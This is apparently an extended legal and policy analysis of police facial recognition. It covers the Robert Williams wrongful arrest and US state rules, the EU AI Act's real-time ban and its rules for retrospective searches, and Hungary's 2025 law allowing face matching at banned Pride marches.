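In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a face search on a still from the shop's video, and the software returned an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police then showed six pictures, including a licence photo of Williams, to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, though she had seen the theft only on video.

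In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about thirty hours. When a detective showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Williams sued with the help of the ACLU. He was the first person known to have been jailed because of a facial recognition error.

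The settlement of June 2024 paid Williams $300,000 and changed the rules for Detroit's police:

- Officers may not arrest someone on the strength of a match alone, or of a match followed directly by a photo line-up.
- Before they put a person in a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime.
- They must use a different photo from the one the software returned, and they may not tell the witness about the match.
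- They must have training in the technology's risks, and defendants must learn that police used it and how.
- The department must review its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These terms go well beyond the "sole basis" rules that Laperruque found in seven states: Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia and Washington. Under such a rule, a match can still be nearly all the evidence police have, and the other evidence need not be independent of the match. The contractor's choice of Williams would have counted as other evidence.

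In the *Final Report* (2022) of the Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology in the Commonwealth, police chief William Brooks of Norwood, Massachusetts, defended the technology by comparing a match to an anonymous tip. He said detectives look for supporting evidence, such as the person's fingerprints or an eyewitness's identification from photos, and drop the lead if they find none.

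Fingerprints would be a real check on a face search match. A photo line-up is a poor one because the search returns the suspect for looking like the person on camera, so an eyewitness who says the two look alike is mostly repeating the software's result. An ordinary tip does not have this problem, since a caller usually names someone for a reason other than their face.

### Whether the laws changed police practice

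Documents obtained by ACLU of Massachusetts (2021) show that the state's Registry of Motor Vehicles used to run hundreds of face searches a year for police, including federal agents and officers from other states. Officers only had to email a request. Staff kept handwritten logs, with more than 70 searches in 2016 and 2017 listed under the name "Karen". The registry refused no requests between 2016 and 2018.

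The new law took effect in July 2021. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022) lists eight requests to the state police in the year from September 2021, seven of them under a court order. There were fourteen in the following thirteen months. Compared with the registry's logs, these figures suggest a steep fall, but the logs included work for outside agencies, while the annual reports count only written requests to the state police. The office also admitted in *Facial Recognition Searches* that the state police could not tell how many of their own 2020 searches would have met the new definition.

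In the later figures, police made four of the fourteen requests without a court order. The stated reason for one was "identity fraud, larceny by check", which may not fit the emergency exception, which the law reserves for a substantial risk of harm.

Montana's law had little police use of facial recognition to change. Sullivan's *Behind the Mask* (2022) reports that the state's criminal intelligence centre received thirteen requests for help with facial recognition in the five years before the law, nine of them involving the US Marshals Service. The centre had no software of its own and passed one request to an agency that did. The Montana Department of Justice's *Legislative Report Facial Recognition for Government Use Act* (2025) recorded no requests and no reported use from July 2024 to June 2025. This may be accurate, but it depends on police forces reporting their own use, and the Montana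 Code Annotated's *Audit* (2025) does not require them to report how many warrants they obtained.

Utah was running 18 searches a week in 2019, a rate of more than 900 a year, mostly for its own police, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Facial recognition search?* (2019). The 2024 law does not require anyone to publish the number of searches or warrants, so the public has no routine way to learn whether the warrant rule reduced searches.

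Police can also avoid a rule by asking someone else to search. ID Tech Wire reported that officers in Maine could get informal searches from outside organisations before 2021, a gap the state's new law aimed to close. *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, where city rules barred them from using facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

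Montana had a similar case just before its law took effect. In June 2023 a sheriff's office asked for help with a burglary, and the state centre referred the request to a regional network in Arizona, according to the Montana Department of Justice's *Legislative Report Facial Recognition for Government Use Act* (2023). The governor signed the law six days after the request. The sheriff could not lawfully use such a result now, because the law also covers results from elsewhere and burglary is not a listed crime.

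Massachusetts police may still receive matches from a private party if no official knowingly asked for them, so they could accept unsolicited tips like those that Project NOLA sends in New Orleans. In October 2025, a House committee recommended a replacement bill, *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025). The commission's recommendations included a warrant requirement.

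### Federal officers

These laws bind only state and local bodies, because a state can control its own staff and databases but cannot regulate how federal officers do their work. Utah passed its 2021 law after reports that federal agencies had used facial recognition on thousands of its driver's licence photos (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2021). The law forbids the use of the state's government image databases for civil immigration cases.

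That protection does not help when federal officers have their own software and photos. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone in the street, and the app compares the person's face with federal databases. According to Department of Homeland Security documents, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the pictures for fifteen years, even those of US citizens. Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

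A Montana police officer who scanned a stranger's face with the same app would need a warrant and probable cause linking that person to a serious crime, except in an emergency. Montana law would not impose either requirement on an ICE officer working in the state.

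## The EU AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act bans police from searching for people live, by face or other bodily trait, in streets, stations and other public places, but lets them run the same search on a recording the next day. Live searches have been rare in the EU, while French and German police together run more than a million face searches of stored photos a year, so the ban does not cover the most common use. Article 26(10) of the Act covers that use separately, but it does not apply until December 2027.

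### The five conditions

The ban is in Article 5(1)(h). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, divide it into five conditions:

1. The system performs remote biometric identification.
2. Someone uses it.
3. It works in real time.
4. The place is publicly accessible.
5. The purpose is law enforcement.

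All five must hold, so a use that fails one of them falls outside the ban.

Identification is remote if it works without people's active involvement, by comparing their faces, voices or way of walking with a reference database. Ceiling cameras in a metro station meet this condition, but a ticket gate that reads passengers' faces does not, because they walk up to it deliberately. Putting up a sign about the cameras does not count as actively involving people. The ban does not cover verification, such as checking a traveller's face against their own passport. According to the Commission, it does cover following a suspect to see which way they run, since one of the exceptions refers to the "localisation" of suspects.

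The second condition limits the ban to those who operate a system. Companies may still sell these systems, and a city may install cameras capable of live identification. In one of the Commission's examples, police put such cameras near places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with gay people. The police may install the cameras but may not use them to identify everyone who passes.

Public places include private property that anyone can enter, even if they need a ticket, such as shops, stadiums and trains. They exclude border checkpoints, prisons, workplaces with controlled entry and online spaces. The ban therefore covers an airport's departure hall but not its passport control.

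The last condition covers the police and anyone acting on their instructions. The Commission gives the example of a shopping mall that scans for shoplifters on its own behalf, which does not break the ban. A mall that scans because the police asked it to would break it. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide by a network of digital rights groups, interpreted the Act as already prohibiting remote biometric identification by private companies, which the Commission's example contradicts. General data-protection law still applies to the mall, however, and can be strict. The Dutch regulator stopped a supermarket from scanning its customers for shoplifters, and a French court ruled against a trial of live facial recognition at two schools.

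### "Without a significant delay"

Article 3(42) of the Act defines a real-time system as one that captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly before they search, but it does not set a limit in minutes.

The Commission considers a delay significant once the person has probably "left the place" where the camera recorded them. In its example of a concert, identification is in real time if software screens the audience as people come in. If the police only film people coming in, and search the film after the concert because something happened there, the identification is retrospective, even if the equipment is the same.

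The result of the test can depend on the place. Twenty minutes into a three-hour concert, the audience is still in the hall, so a search of the entrance film would be live. Twenty minutes after a train has left, most of the people filmed on the platform have gone, so the same search would be retrospective. Police could therefore avoid the ban more easily at a station than at a concert. The clause on short delays should limit this, but a court would have to decide how long a delay can be and still count as short, and whether "the place" means the platform, the station or the whole network. A dispute about Hungary's 2025 facial recognition law depends on the meaning of "real time".

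Searches made with a phone are harder to classify. If an officer covertly photographs someone and immediately searches a database, the Commission thinks the ban may apply "depending on the circumstances", which it does not list. The search looks live, since the person is probably still in the street. If the officer takes the photograph openly and the person stands still for it, the person is arguably taking an active part. The identification would then not be remote, and neither the ban nor Article 26(10) would apply.

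### The three exceptions

Police may search live if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to find missing people, or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of a crime listed in the Act's Annex II, if national law punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

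Annex II lists sixteen kinds of crime, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not theft or burglary. In another of the Commission's examples, police investigating a series of burglaries set up live cameras in one neighbourhood for a single weekend to look for one suspect. Even such a narrow search is illegal, because Annex II doesn't cover burglary. Scanning the crowd outside a football match for a general list of wanted people is also illegal, even if some of them are wanted for murder, because nothing links the people on the list to the match.

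The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law permitting live searches for some or all of the three purposes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, police there must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit each use in time and area. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before the police act on it.

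Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the exceptions will vary by country because national criminal laws differ. EU governments could not agree on a common definition of rape, for instance. Annex II also includes the crimes that the International Criminal Court tries, but Italy has not made them crimes in its own law.

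### What Article 26(10) requires for old photos and recordings

Retrospective identification is legal, but the Act classes the systems that do it as high-risk. Their makers and users therefore have general duties, such as keeping logs and having competent staff oversee the system. Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, adds rules for police:

- When they search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must ask a judge or an administrative authority for authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours.
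- If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search.
- They may not search in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of a crime or a missing person.
- They may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, on the basis of the system's output alone.
- They must record each use in the police file and report on their use every year to the national regulators.

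| | Live search in public | Retrospective search |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Annex II crimes only | Any crime |
| National law needed under the AI Act | Yes | No |
| Authorisation | Before use, or a request within 24 hours in an emergency | A request before use or within 48 hours, with no emergency needed |
| Who authorises | Judge or independent authority | Judge or administrative authority subject to judicial review |
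| Reports to regulators | Each use | Once a year |

Giannini and Tas describe the authorising bodies as the same for both kinds of search, but Article 26(10) does not require an administrative authority to be independent. The article also sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so police may have a result for days before anyone reviews the search.

A French case shows what authorisation might prevent. After riots in the summer of 2023, gendarmes investigating damage to public buildings suspected two people and loaded their pictures into Briefcam, a program that searches video. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) reports that the software identified both, and that the investigation later showed neither had taken part in the damage. The gendarmes had not asked for the judicial authorisation that French law already required, and the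 case file did not mention the search. Article 26(10) would also require authorisation for a search like this, because the police already had suspects, and would require them to record it.

### The exemption for an "initial identification"

The only exemption from the duty to get authorisation is for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective, verifiable facts "directly linked to the offence". The ordinary police face search fits this exemption well, since it starts from a picture of an unknown offender.

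Suppose again that a man steals a jacket from a shop. The police may not search for his face in real time, because theft is not in Annex II. The next day, a detective may compare a still from the shop's camera with the police database without authorisation, because this is an initial identification. If that search produces a name, the police need authorisation to look for the man's face in a month of recordings from the train station. Washington State's law treats these last two searches the same way as the Act does. Montana's is stricter about the still, because it does not allow face searches for theft.

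The duty to get authorisation covers only searches for a person "suspected or convicted" of a crime, so police looking for a witness do not need authorisation. Their search must still be linked to a crime, and every use of the system must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific one.

The exemption depends on the purpose of the search and does not limit its size. Identifying one robber from a still image clearly qualifies. Whether police could use it to identify everyone filmed near a broken window at a demonstration is less clear. The stronger argument is that they could not, because being nearby is not a fact "directly linked to the offence", and identifying the whole crowd is more than the investigation strictly needs. But the police would decide for themselves whether the exemption applied, so no authority would check their decision before the search.

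### How often European police use each kind

Law enforcement authorities in sixteen of the EU's 27 member states were using retrospective facial recognition in criminal investigations, and another four were expected to follow, according to an October 2021 report cited by Tracol. More member states probably use it now. Counts of searches are harder to find, and the available ones measure different things.

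| Country | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| France | Face searches of the police file, 2024 | 1 million |
| Germany | Searches of the federal police system, 2023 | 117,894 |
| Austria | Uses of the software from late 2019, as reported in September 2021 | 581 |
| Netherlands | Photos in the police database, end of 2021 | 2.65 million |

The French number comes from a 2026 written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In 2019 it was 375,000. The file, known as the TAJ, holds records of people the police have suspected of crimes. It grew from 9 million records in 2018 to 16.9 million, according to *Fiche TAJ*, a briefing by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. In October 2024 the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, reprimanded two ministries because too many of the records were wrong.

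In Germany the number of facial recognition searches rose from 91,767 in 2022 to 117,894 in 2023, according to *New police technology in Germany unleashed* (2024). Most identified nobody. Criminal police identified 1,683 people with the system in 2023 and 1,833 in 2025, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026). In 2025 they also received about 22,000 "investigative leads", in which the system found a similarity but no definite match, twice as many as the year before. The Austrian police had a higher success rate, identifying 83 suspects in 581 uses, or one in seven. In July 2021 the Dutch police deleted 218,000 photos that should not have been in the database, which gives an idea of whose faces they search, though not of how often they search.

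Nobody appears to have published a count of live searches in the EU. There have been trials, such as one with four cameras at Brussels airport in 2017. EDRi wrote in 2024 that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live public facial recognition. Live searches in the EU are so few that nearly all police use of facial recognition is retrospective, whether one counts searches or faces.

The Act will do little to improve these figures for the public. The Commission must publish annual reports on live use, but those on retrospective use go to regulators, who do not have to publish them. A police force may also combine many uses into one total in those reports.

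### How many searches the exemption frees

No government divides its searches into initial identifications and searches for known suspects. But the French, German and Austrian systems are meant to compare an unknown face with a file of known people, so the exemption probably covers most of their searches. The authorisation rule would then apply mainly to the less common searches in which police look for a known face in recorded video, as the French gendarmes did.

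A practical reason for the exemption is that no court system would carefully examine a million requests a year, or more than 2,700 a day. The American states that require a warrant or court order for an ordinary search deal with far smaller numbers. Massachusetts state police, for example, handled fourteen requests in thirteen months. But the warrant rule may be one reason those numbers are so small. The French total shows how many searches police make when they need no outside approval, so it doesn't prove that authorisation is impossible.

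Some of the French searches may not qualify for the exemption. *Utilisation illégale de la reconnaissance faciale et fichage de la population*, a written question from the deputy Édouard Bénard to the interior minister, cites a March 2026 report by the investigative outlet Disclose that police were using their work phones to compare people's faces with the TAJ during identity checks. French law allows face searches of the file only in judicial investigations and only by specially authorised officers, according to another written question to the Assemblée nationale. The police inspectorate's report for 2023 had already described the file as "frequently used" in street checks. Members of the gendarmerie replied that use of the file is closely monitored, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. That article dates face matching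 on the phones to 2025, so the phones probably do not explain the million searches of 2024.

A random identity check is not linked to a crime, so it cannot be an initial identification of a suspect. If the identification counts as remote, it is either a live search, which the Act already bans, or a retrospective search with no link to a crime, which Article 26(10) will prohibit. If it is not remote because the person cooperates, neither rule applies and French law is the main protection. The French rules are strict as written, and the complaint is that officers ignore them.

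### When the rules start

The ban on live searches has applied to both old and new systems since 2 February 2025. Penalties for breaking it took effect on 2 August 2025, but before then people could ask a national court to stop a prohibited use.

The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 26(10), were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems. Technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

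Under the amended Article 111, the duties in Article 26(10) apply to a system already on the market or in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that keeps its present software unchanged therefore need not comply until then, more than five years after the ban on live searches began.

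The grace period also covers systems that police have not bought yet. According to the regulation's preamble, eligibility depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. A force that buys a program in 2029 can still use the grace period if the maker lawfully sold the same program to someone else before December 2027 and has not changed its design. Frequent updates may shorten the period, because a significant change ends it. The preamble does not define how large a change has to be to count as significant.

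### Why the ban covers only live searches

The EU's data-protection bodies wanted a broader ban. Tracol traces the negotiations from June 2020, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called for a temporary ban on automated recognition in public spaces. That September, the Commission said it might consider a ban. Its proposal of April 2021 prohibited only real-time use by police, with exceptions for serious crime. In June 2021, more than 175 organisations and experts called for an outright ban on biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance. Two weeks later, the Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, asked for a ban on automated recognition of people in public "in any context", which does not distinguish between live and recorded images. The European Parliament also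 wanted a stricter ban on live use. The final Act kept the Commission's distinction between live and recorded images, so lawmakers left retrospective searches out of the ban on purpose.

Recital 32 of the Act's preamble gives the reasons for treating live searches as worse. They can affect the private life of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining demonstrations. They also have immediate effects and leave little opportunity to check or correct a result.

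Giannini and Tas reply that retrospective searches may be at least as invasive. They can draw on more data than a live camera captures, and the police have more time to process it. People who fear that the police could identify them months after a demonstration may also stay at home. A live camera can only find people already on its list, but Tracol adds that police could search footage of a protest from years earlier for someone who has since become a political opponent.

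The recital's argument about correction is only partly convincing. An officer who gets a live alert has seconds to decide whether to stop someone, while a detective with a match from an old photo can spend a week checking it but may not take that time. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams fifteen months after the theft, and all ten wrongful arrests described earlier followed retrospective searches, though American police have rarely run live searches.

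The argument about scale works better for some retrospective searches than for others. When police compare one still with a file of suspects, they analyse the face of one person in a public place, and passers-by have little reason to feel watched. When they run software over every recording from a city's cameras, they analyse everyone who walked past, just as a live system does. The Act puts both in the same category. Article 26(10) partly makes up for this by requiring authorisation when police look for a known suspect in recordings, while usually exempting the search of a single still. But police could also claim the exemption for a search to identify the people in a crowd, which is the kind most likely to keep people away from a protest.

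### The Law Enforcement Directive

Until Article 26(10) applies, the main EU law on retrospective searches is the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police handle personal data. Article 26(10) leaves the Directive in force. Under Article 10 of the Directive, police may process biometric data to identify someone only if it is "strictly necessary", if there are appropriate safeguards, and if EU or national law authorises it. The Directive also requires police to assess high-risk processing in advance, and prohibits profiling that discriminates based on data such as race or political opinions. It has no exemption for initial identifications, so the detective with the image from the shop must also meet the strict necessity test. But the Directive does not require a judge to approve each search.

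The need for a legal basis is a more serious obstacle in some countries. According to Giannini and Tas, many of them, including Italy and the Netherlands, copied Article 10 of the Directive into national law without passing a specific law on police use of biometric data. The European Data Protection Board considers such a copy too vague to serve as a legal basis. If the Board is right, police in those countries may be breaking the Directive when they run an ordinary face search, unless another national law authorises it. EDRi argued from the AI Act that retrospective police searches are effectively banned until each country updates its law. The Directive is a better basis for that conclusion. Article 26(10) of the Act does not support it, because it only allows countries to pass stricter laws, whereas the rule on live searches requires a national law.

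For live searches, however, Recital 38 makes the ban and its exceptions a special rule that takes precedence over Article 10 of the Directive. Giannini and Tas worry that this could let police avoid the Directive's limits, but they accept that a country can use the exceptions only after passing its own law, which would supply the missing legal basis.

The Commission's example of a protest organiser shows how the Directive can apply to a search that the ban does not cover. In an imaginary country, organising a protest without notifying the authorities is a crime with a maximum sentence of six months. To identify an organiser, the police compare faces in street camera video with photos from social media. Looking for the organiser live would be illegal, because the crime is not in Annex II. The retrospective search is not prohibited, and police could argue that it is an initial identification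 and needs no authorisation.

But the European Commission doubts that such a search would be strictly necessary under the Directive. It based the example on *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the Moscow police used facial recognition to identify a protester and then find him in the metro. The European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It found no pressing social need for the technology, since he had posed no risk to public order or transport safety, and it criticized both the retrospective and the live use. All EU countries are parties to the Convention, so their police have to meet that standard for both kinds of search.

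Regulators have sometimes enforced these limits. In February 2021 Sweden's data-protection authority found that the police had unlawfully used a facial recognition app. After the Briefcam case, the CNIL ordered the French interior ministry to remove the software's face recognition function or switch it off by default. But both decisions came after the police had used the technology. The French gendarmes had left their search out of the case file, so it came to light only because of an administrative inquiry.

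## Hungary's 2025 facial recognition law and the limit of "real time"

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the EU's ban on live identification took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended a Pride march. Civil society groups argued that the law broke the ban. The European Commission said that whether it did depended on when the police ran the search.

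### What the amendments changed

Act III of 2025 amended three older acts, on assemblies, on infractions and on facial image analysis. An infraction (*szabálysértés*) is a petty offence that ranks below a crime. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* reports that parliament passed the amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. They took effect on 15 April 2025. The adopted text, Országgyűlés' *a gyülekezési jogról szóló 2018. évi LV. törvénynek a gyermekek védelmével összefüggő* (2025), made three main changes:

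- It banned any assembly that breaks section 6/A of the Child Protection Act, which restricted content showing or promoting homosexuality or gender change to minors.
- It made organising or attending such an assembly an infraction. Participants commit it only if they stay after police at the scene have announced that the assembly is prohibited.
- It let police, courts and other authorities use facial recognition to identify an unknown suspect in any infraction. Previously they could do so only if the infraction was punishable by custody.

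Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Organisers faced up to a year in prison, because organising a prohibited assembly is a crime. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals by Hungarian rights groups for changing the law, Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, held that an assembly was prohibited if homosexuality or transgender identity appeared in it in any way.

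The face-matching rule does not mention assemblies and applies to jaywalkers as well as marchers.

### Two ways to match a face

Both of Hungary's matching procedures use a register run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which is separate from the police. The register holds facial templates made from photos on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from criminal and asylum records. The institute deletes the photos after making the templates but keeps a code that links each template to the database the photo came from. Nearly every adult with an official document is therefore in the register, whereas the French police file is limited to suspects.

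In the standard procedure, as EDRi describes it:

1. The police send the institute an image and a request.
2. The institute's experts turn the image into a template and compare it with the register.
3. The experts may ask for the original photos of possible matches.
4. Two experts examine the images independently, and the result counts as a match only if both agree.
5. The institute sends the police the code, which they use to obtain the person's photo from the government database.

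The automatic procedure is for infractions and police identity checks, and leaves out the experts:

1. The police connect directly to the institute's system and submit a still image.
2. The system makes a template and returns the codes of the five closest matches.
3. The police obtain the photos and decide which of the five, if any, is the suspect.

At least four of the five codes point to the wrong person, unless several belong to the same person's documents. The police use the weaker check for the less serious offences, where they have the least reason to spend time on a doubtful match. A wrongly identified person may also have to pay before anyone corrects the mistake. According to the rights groups' proposals, appealing a fine for an assembly infraction does not suspend it, and the tax authority collects it after thirty days.

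### During the march, that evening and a week later

The Commission reads the AI Act's definition to mean that a search is no longer in real time once the person has probably left the place where the picture was taken. If police photograph a marcher at three in the afternoon, after announcing that the march is prohibited, a search run once the marcher has probably left would not be in real time.

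If an officer submits the picture five minutes later, the search is in real time. Using still images instead of video doesn't change this, because the definition concerns the time between capture and identification. A march complicates the Commission's test, since a marcher leaves the street corner within a minute but may stay in the crowd for hours. If "the place" meant the corner, almost any search at a march would be retrospective. It makes more sense to treat the whole march as the place, because the police can still pick the person out of the crowd.

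If the officer submits the picture at ten that evening, the marcher has probably gone home, and the search is retrospective under the Commission's test. A lawyer could argue that seven hours still counts as one of the short delays the definition includes, but the argument is not strong. A search a week later is retrospective under any interpretation.

EDRi's analysis relies on Recital 17 of the AI Act, which counts "near-live" material as real-time. The same recital also supports the opposite reading, because it describes retrospective identification as using pictures generated before the use of the system. Read literally, that description would cover every still photo, since a photo must exist before anyone can search with it. Police could then escape the ban by taking a photo and searching immediately afterwards, so "near-live" has to cover at least that case.

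The two sides are closer on timing than they seem. EDRi objects that the Hungarian law does not require the police to wait until after the demonstration, which implies that the ban would not cover a search made after a genuine delay. EDRi mainly argues that a law authorises real-time identification if it lets police connect directly to the system and sets no minimum delay, whether or not the police use the system that way.

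That claim goes further than the ban, which prohibits using a real-time system but not having one. Police in Budapest who always waited until the next day to run searches would not break the ban. But the Hungarian law could not make a search during the march legal, because it has none of the safeguards that the AI Act requires of a national law on live searches.

One phrase in the amended law does support EDRi. The law lists "interrupting" infractions among the register's purposes, along with preventing and detecting them, and police can interrupt an offence only while it is happening.

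The groups also had to assume that police could connect to the system from a demonstration and that the pictures came from police video, and they filed a freedom of information request to check. Hungarian groups later reported in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly* that the authorities had systematically obstructed requests for basic information about the system's capacity and oversight.

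The Commission did not take a side. A spokesperson told Zsiros, in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, that legality would depend on whether police used the software in real time or after the event. In the same article, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, said the plan was illegal because police may not use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters who have no link to serious crime. Benifei is right about live searches, but the spokesperson's answer describes the AI Act more accurately for a search made the following week.

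### Whether an infraction counts as "law enforcement"

The ban applies only to law enforcement, which the AI Act defines by reference to "criminal offences". Hungary classes attendance at a banned march as an infraction. If infractions fall outside that definition, the ban would not apply even to a search during the march. Article 26(10), the Act's future rule on retrospective police searches, would not apply either.

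EDRi first argues that Hungarian data-protection law treats infraction procedures as criminal procedures. This overstates the law. The definition EDRi quotes lists criminal and infraction proceedings separately, which shows that the same data-protection rules cover both, but not that an infraction is a crime.

The argument from EU case law is better, because a country's own label does not decide whether an offence is criminal. In case C-439/19, the EU's Court of Justice used three criteria to decide this: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the nature of the penalty. Attending a banned march does not meet the first, at least on paper, because Hungarian law treats it as an infraction. But the infraction exists to punish and deter, and EDRi adds that the European Court of Human Rights has treated minor offences connected with assemblies as criminal. The penalty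 is the most contestable point, since it is a modest fine that the authorities cannot convert into custody.

Organising a banned march is a crime, so police who scanned a crowd to find the organisers would plainly be enforcing criminal law. They would also be scanning the ordinary participants at the same time.

Another argument against the opposite view is that it would let police scan a crowd live for people who had dropped litter but not for a burglar, because burglary is a crime and the exceptions to the ban leave it out. A court would probably hold that the ban covers the infraction. None of the exceptions would then help the police, because the exception for suspects requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, and even organising a banned march carries a maximum of one.

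### Rules that apply whatever the delay

A search run a week after the march would still have to comply with other European law, as Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and Remport, who work for four digital and civil rights groups, argue in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*.

European regulators interpret the Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity test as excluding processing "of a general or systematic nature". A rule that allows facial recognition for every infraction, however trivial, is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The facts in Hungary also closely resemble those of *Glukhin v. Russia*, the case of the Moscow protester.

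The paper also questions the offence itself. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland for refusing to authorise a march for minority rights, and against Russia for banning Pride marches and punishing participants. If a country may not ban the march, police have no legitimate offence to investigate, so a search cannot be strictly necessary.

These arguments are stronger than the one about real time because they do not depend on when the police ran the search. They take longer to have any effect, though, because someone usually has to bring a case. A marcher whose photo the police searched without finding a match would not know there was anything to challenge.

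### The marches of 2025

The police banned the 2025 Budapest Pride, but the city held it on 28 June as a municipal event. Organisers estimated the crowd at 100,000 to 200,000, according to Wahl's *Hungary* (2025), a chronology of rule-of-law developments. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), puts attendance at 200,000 to 300,000. After the event, the police announced that they would not start proceedings against participants.

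Fining everyone would have been difficult in any case. Searching for a single photo of each of 100,000 marchers would have returned half a million possible matches for officers to check by eye.

The march in the southern city of Pécs on 4 October was a clearer test because it was legally an assembly rather than a municipal event. The police banned it, the Kúria upheld the ban, and about 10,000 people came, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026).

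ECNL reports that people saw facial recognition vans at both marches, but this doesn't prove that police identified anyone. There is no public record of a fine based on a face match at either march, nor any official account of what the vans did. Hungary did already have a system that could work from mobile cameras. *A mesterséges intelligencia alkalmazásának hatása az alapjogokra* (Remport, 2020) describes this system, which the national security service ran separately from the forensic institute's. It produced 6,000 hits in 2018, which led to 209 identity checks, and police took four people in.

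Prosecutors did pursue the organisers, charging Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, in January 2026 and the organiser of the Pécs march, Géza Buzás-Hábel, in February. Police did not need facial recognition to find either of them. By the time he was charged, Buzás-Hábel and four organisations had taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights.

Nearly fifty groups had asked the Commission to act before the Budapest march. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) reports that in October 2025 several of them asked it to open an infringement procedure, through which it can take a country to the Court of Justice. ECNL wrote the following year that Hungary's use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged". The Commission won an older case against Hungary over the child-protection law on which the assembly ban depended. On 21 April 2026 the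 Court of Justice held that the law violated EU law, including the Union's founding values. The ruling left the assembly ban with almost nothing to enforce, but it did not decide whether the face-matching rules were lawful.

### What parliament repealed in 2026

Viktor Orbán, whose government introduced the amendments, lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. Budapest Pride took place again on 27 June, while the ban was still formally law.

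On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the child-protection law, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports. The new wording protects under-18s from material that can "seriously impair" their development, and no longer bans portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity. The assembly ban relies on that law, so it no longer covers Pride marches.

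The face-matching amendment, however, still appears to be in force. The bill that the government submitted in September amended six acts, on child protection, advertising, criminal records, the media, education and elections, according to Ancsy's *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot* (2026). That list includes none of the three acts that parliament changed in March 2025. Human Rights Watch welcomed the bill in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) but described the job as "not finished".

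Police can therefore still run a face search for any infraction, which protesters can easily commit. *A tiltakozás alapjog!* (Hegyi, 2026), a paper for the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, describes police using mass identity checks and traffic offences against demonstrations that go beyond their notified place or time. A marcher who steps off the pavement may be breaking a traffic rule, and that is enough to allow a search. Hegyi wants parliament to limit facial recognition at assemblies to identifying people who commit violence.

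In June 2026 the other rights groups asked for a smaller first step, restoring the pre-2025 rule, followed by public consultation on which offences justify a search. The old rule also allowed police to match faces automatically, but only for infractions punishable by custody, which do not include attending a banned march.

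## Live and retrospective facial recognition in Britain

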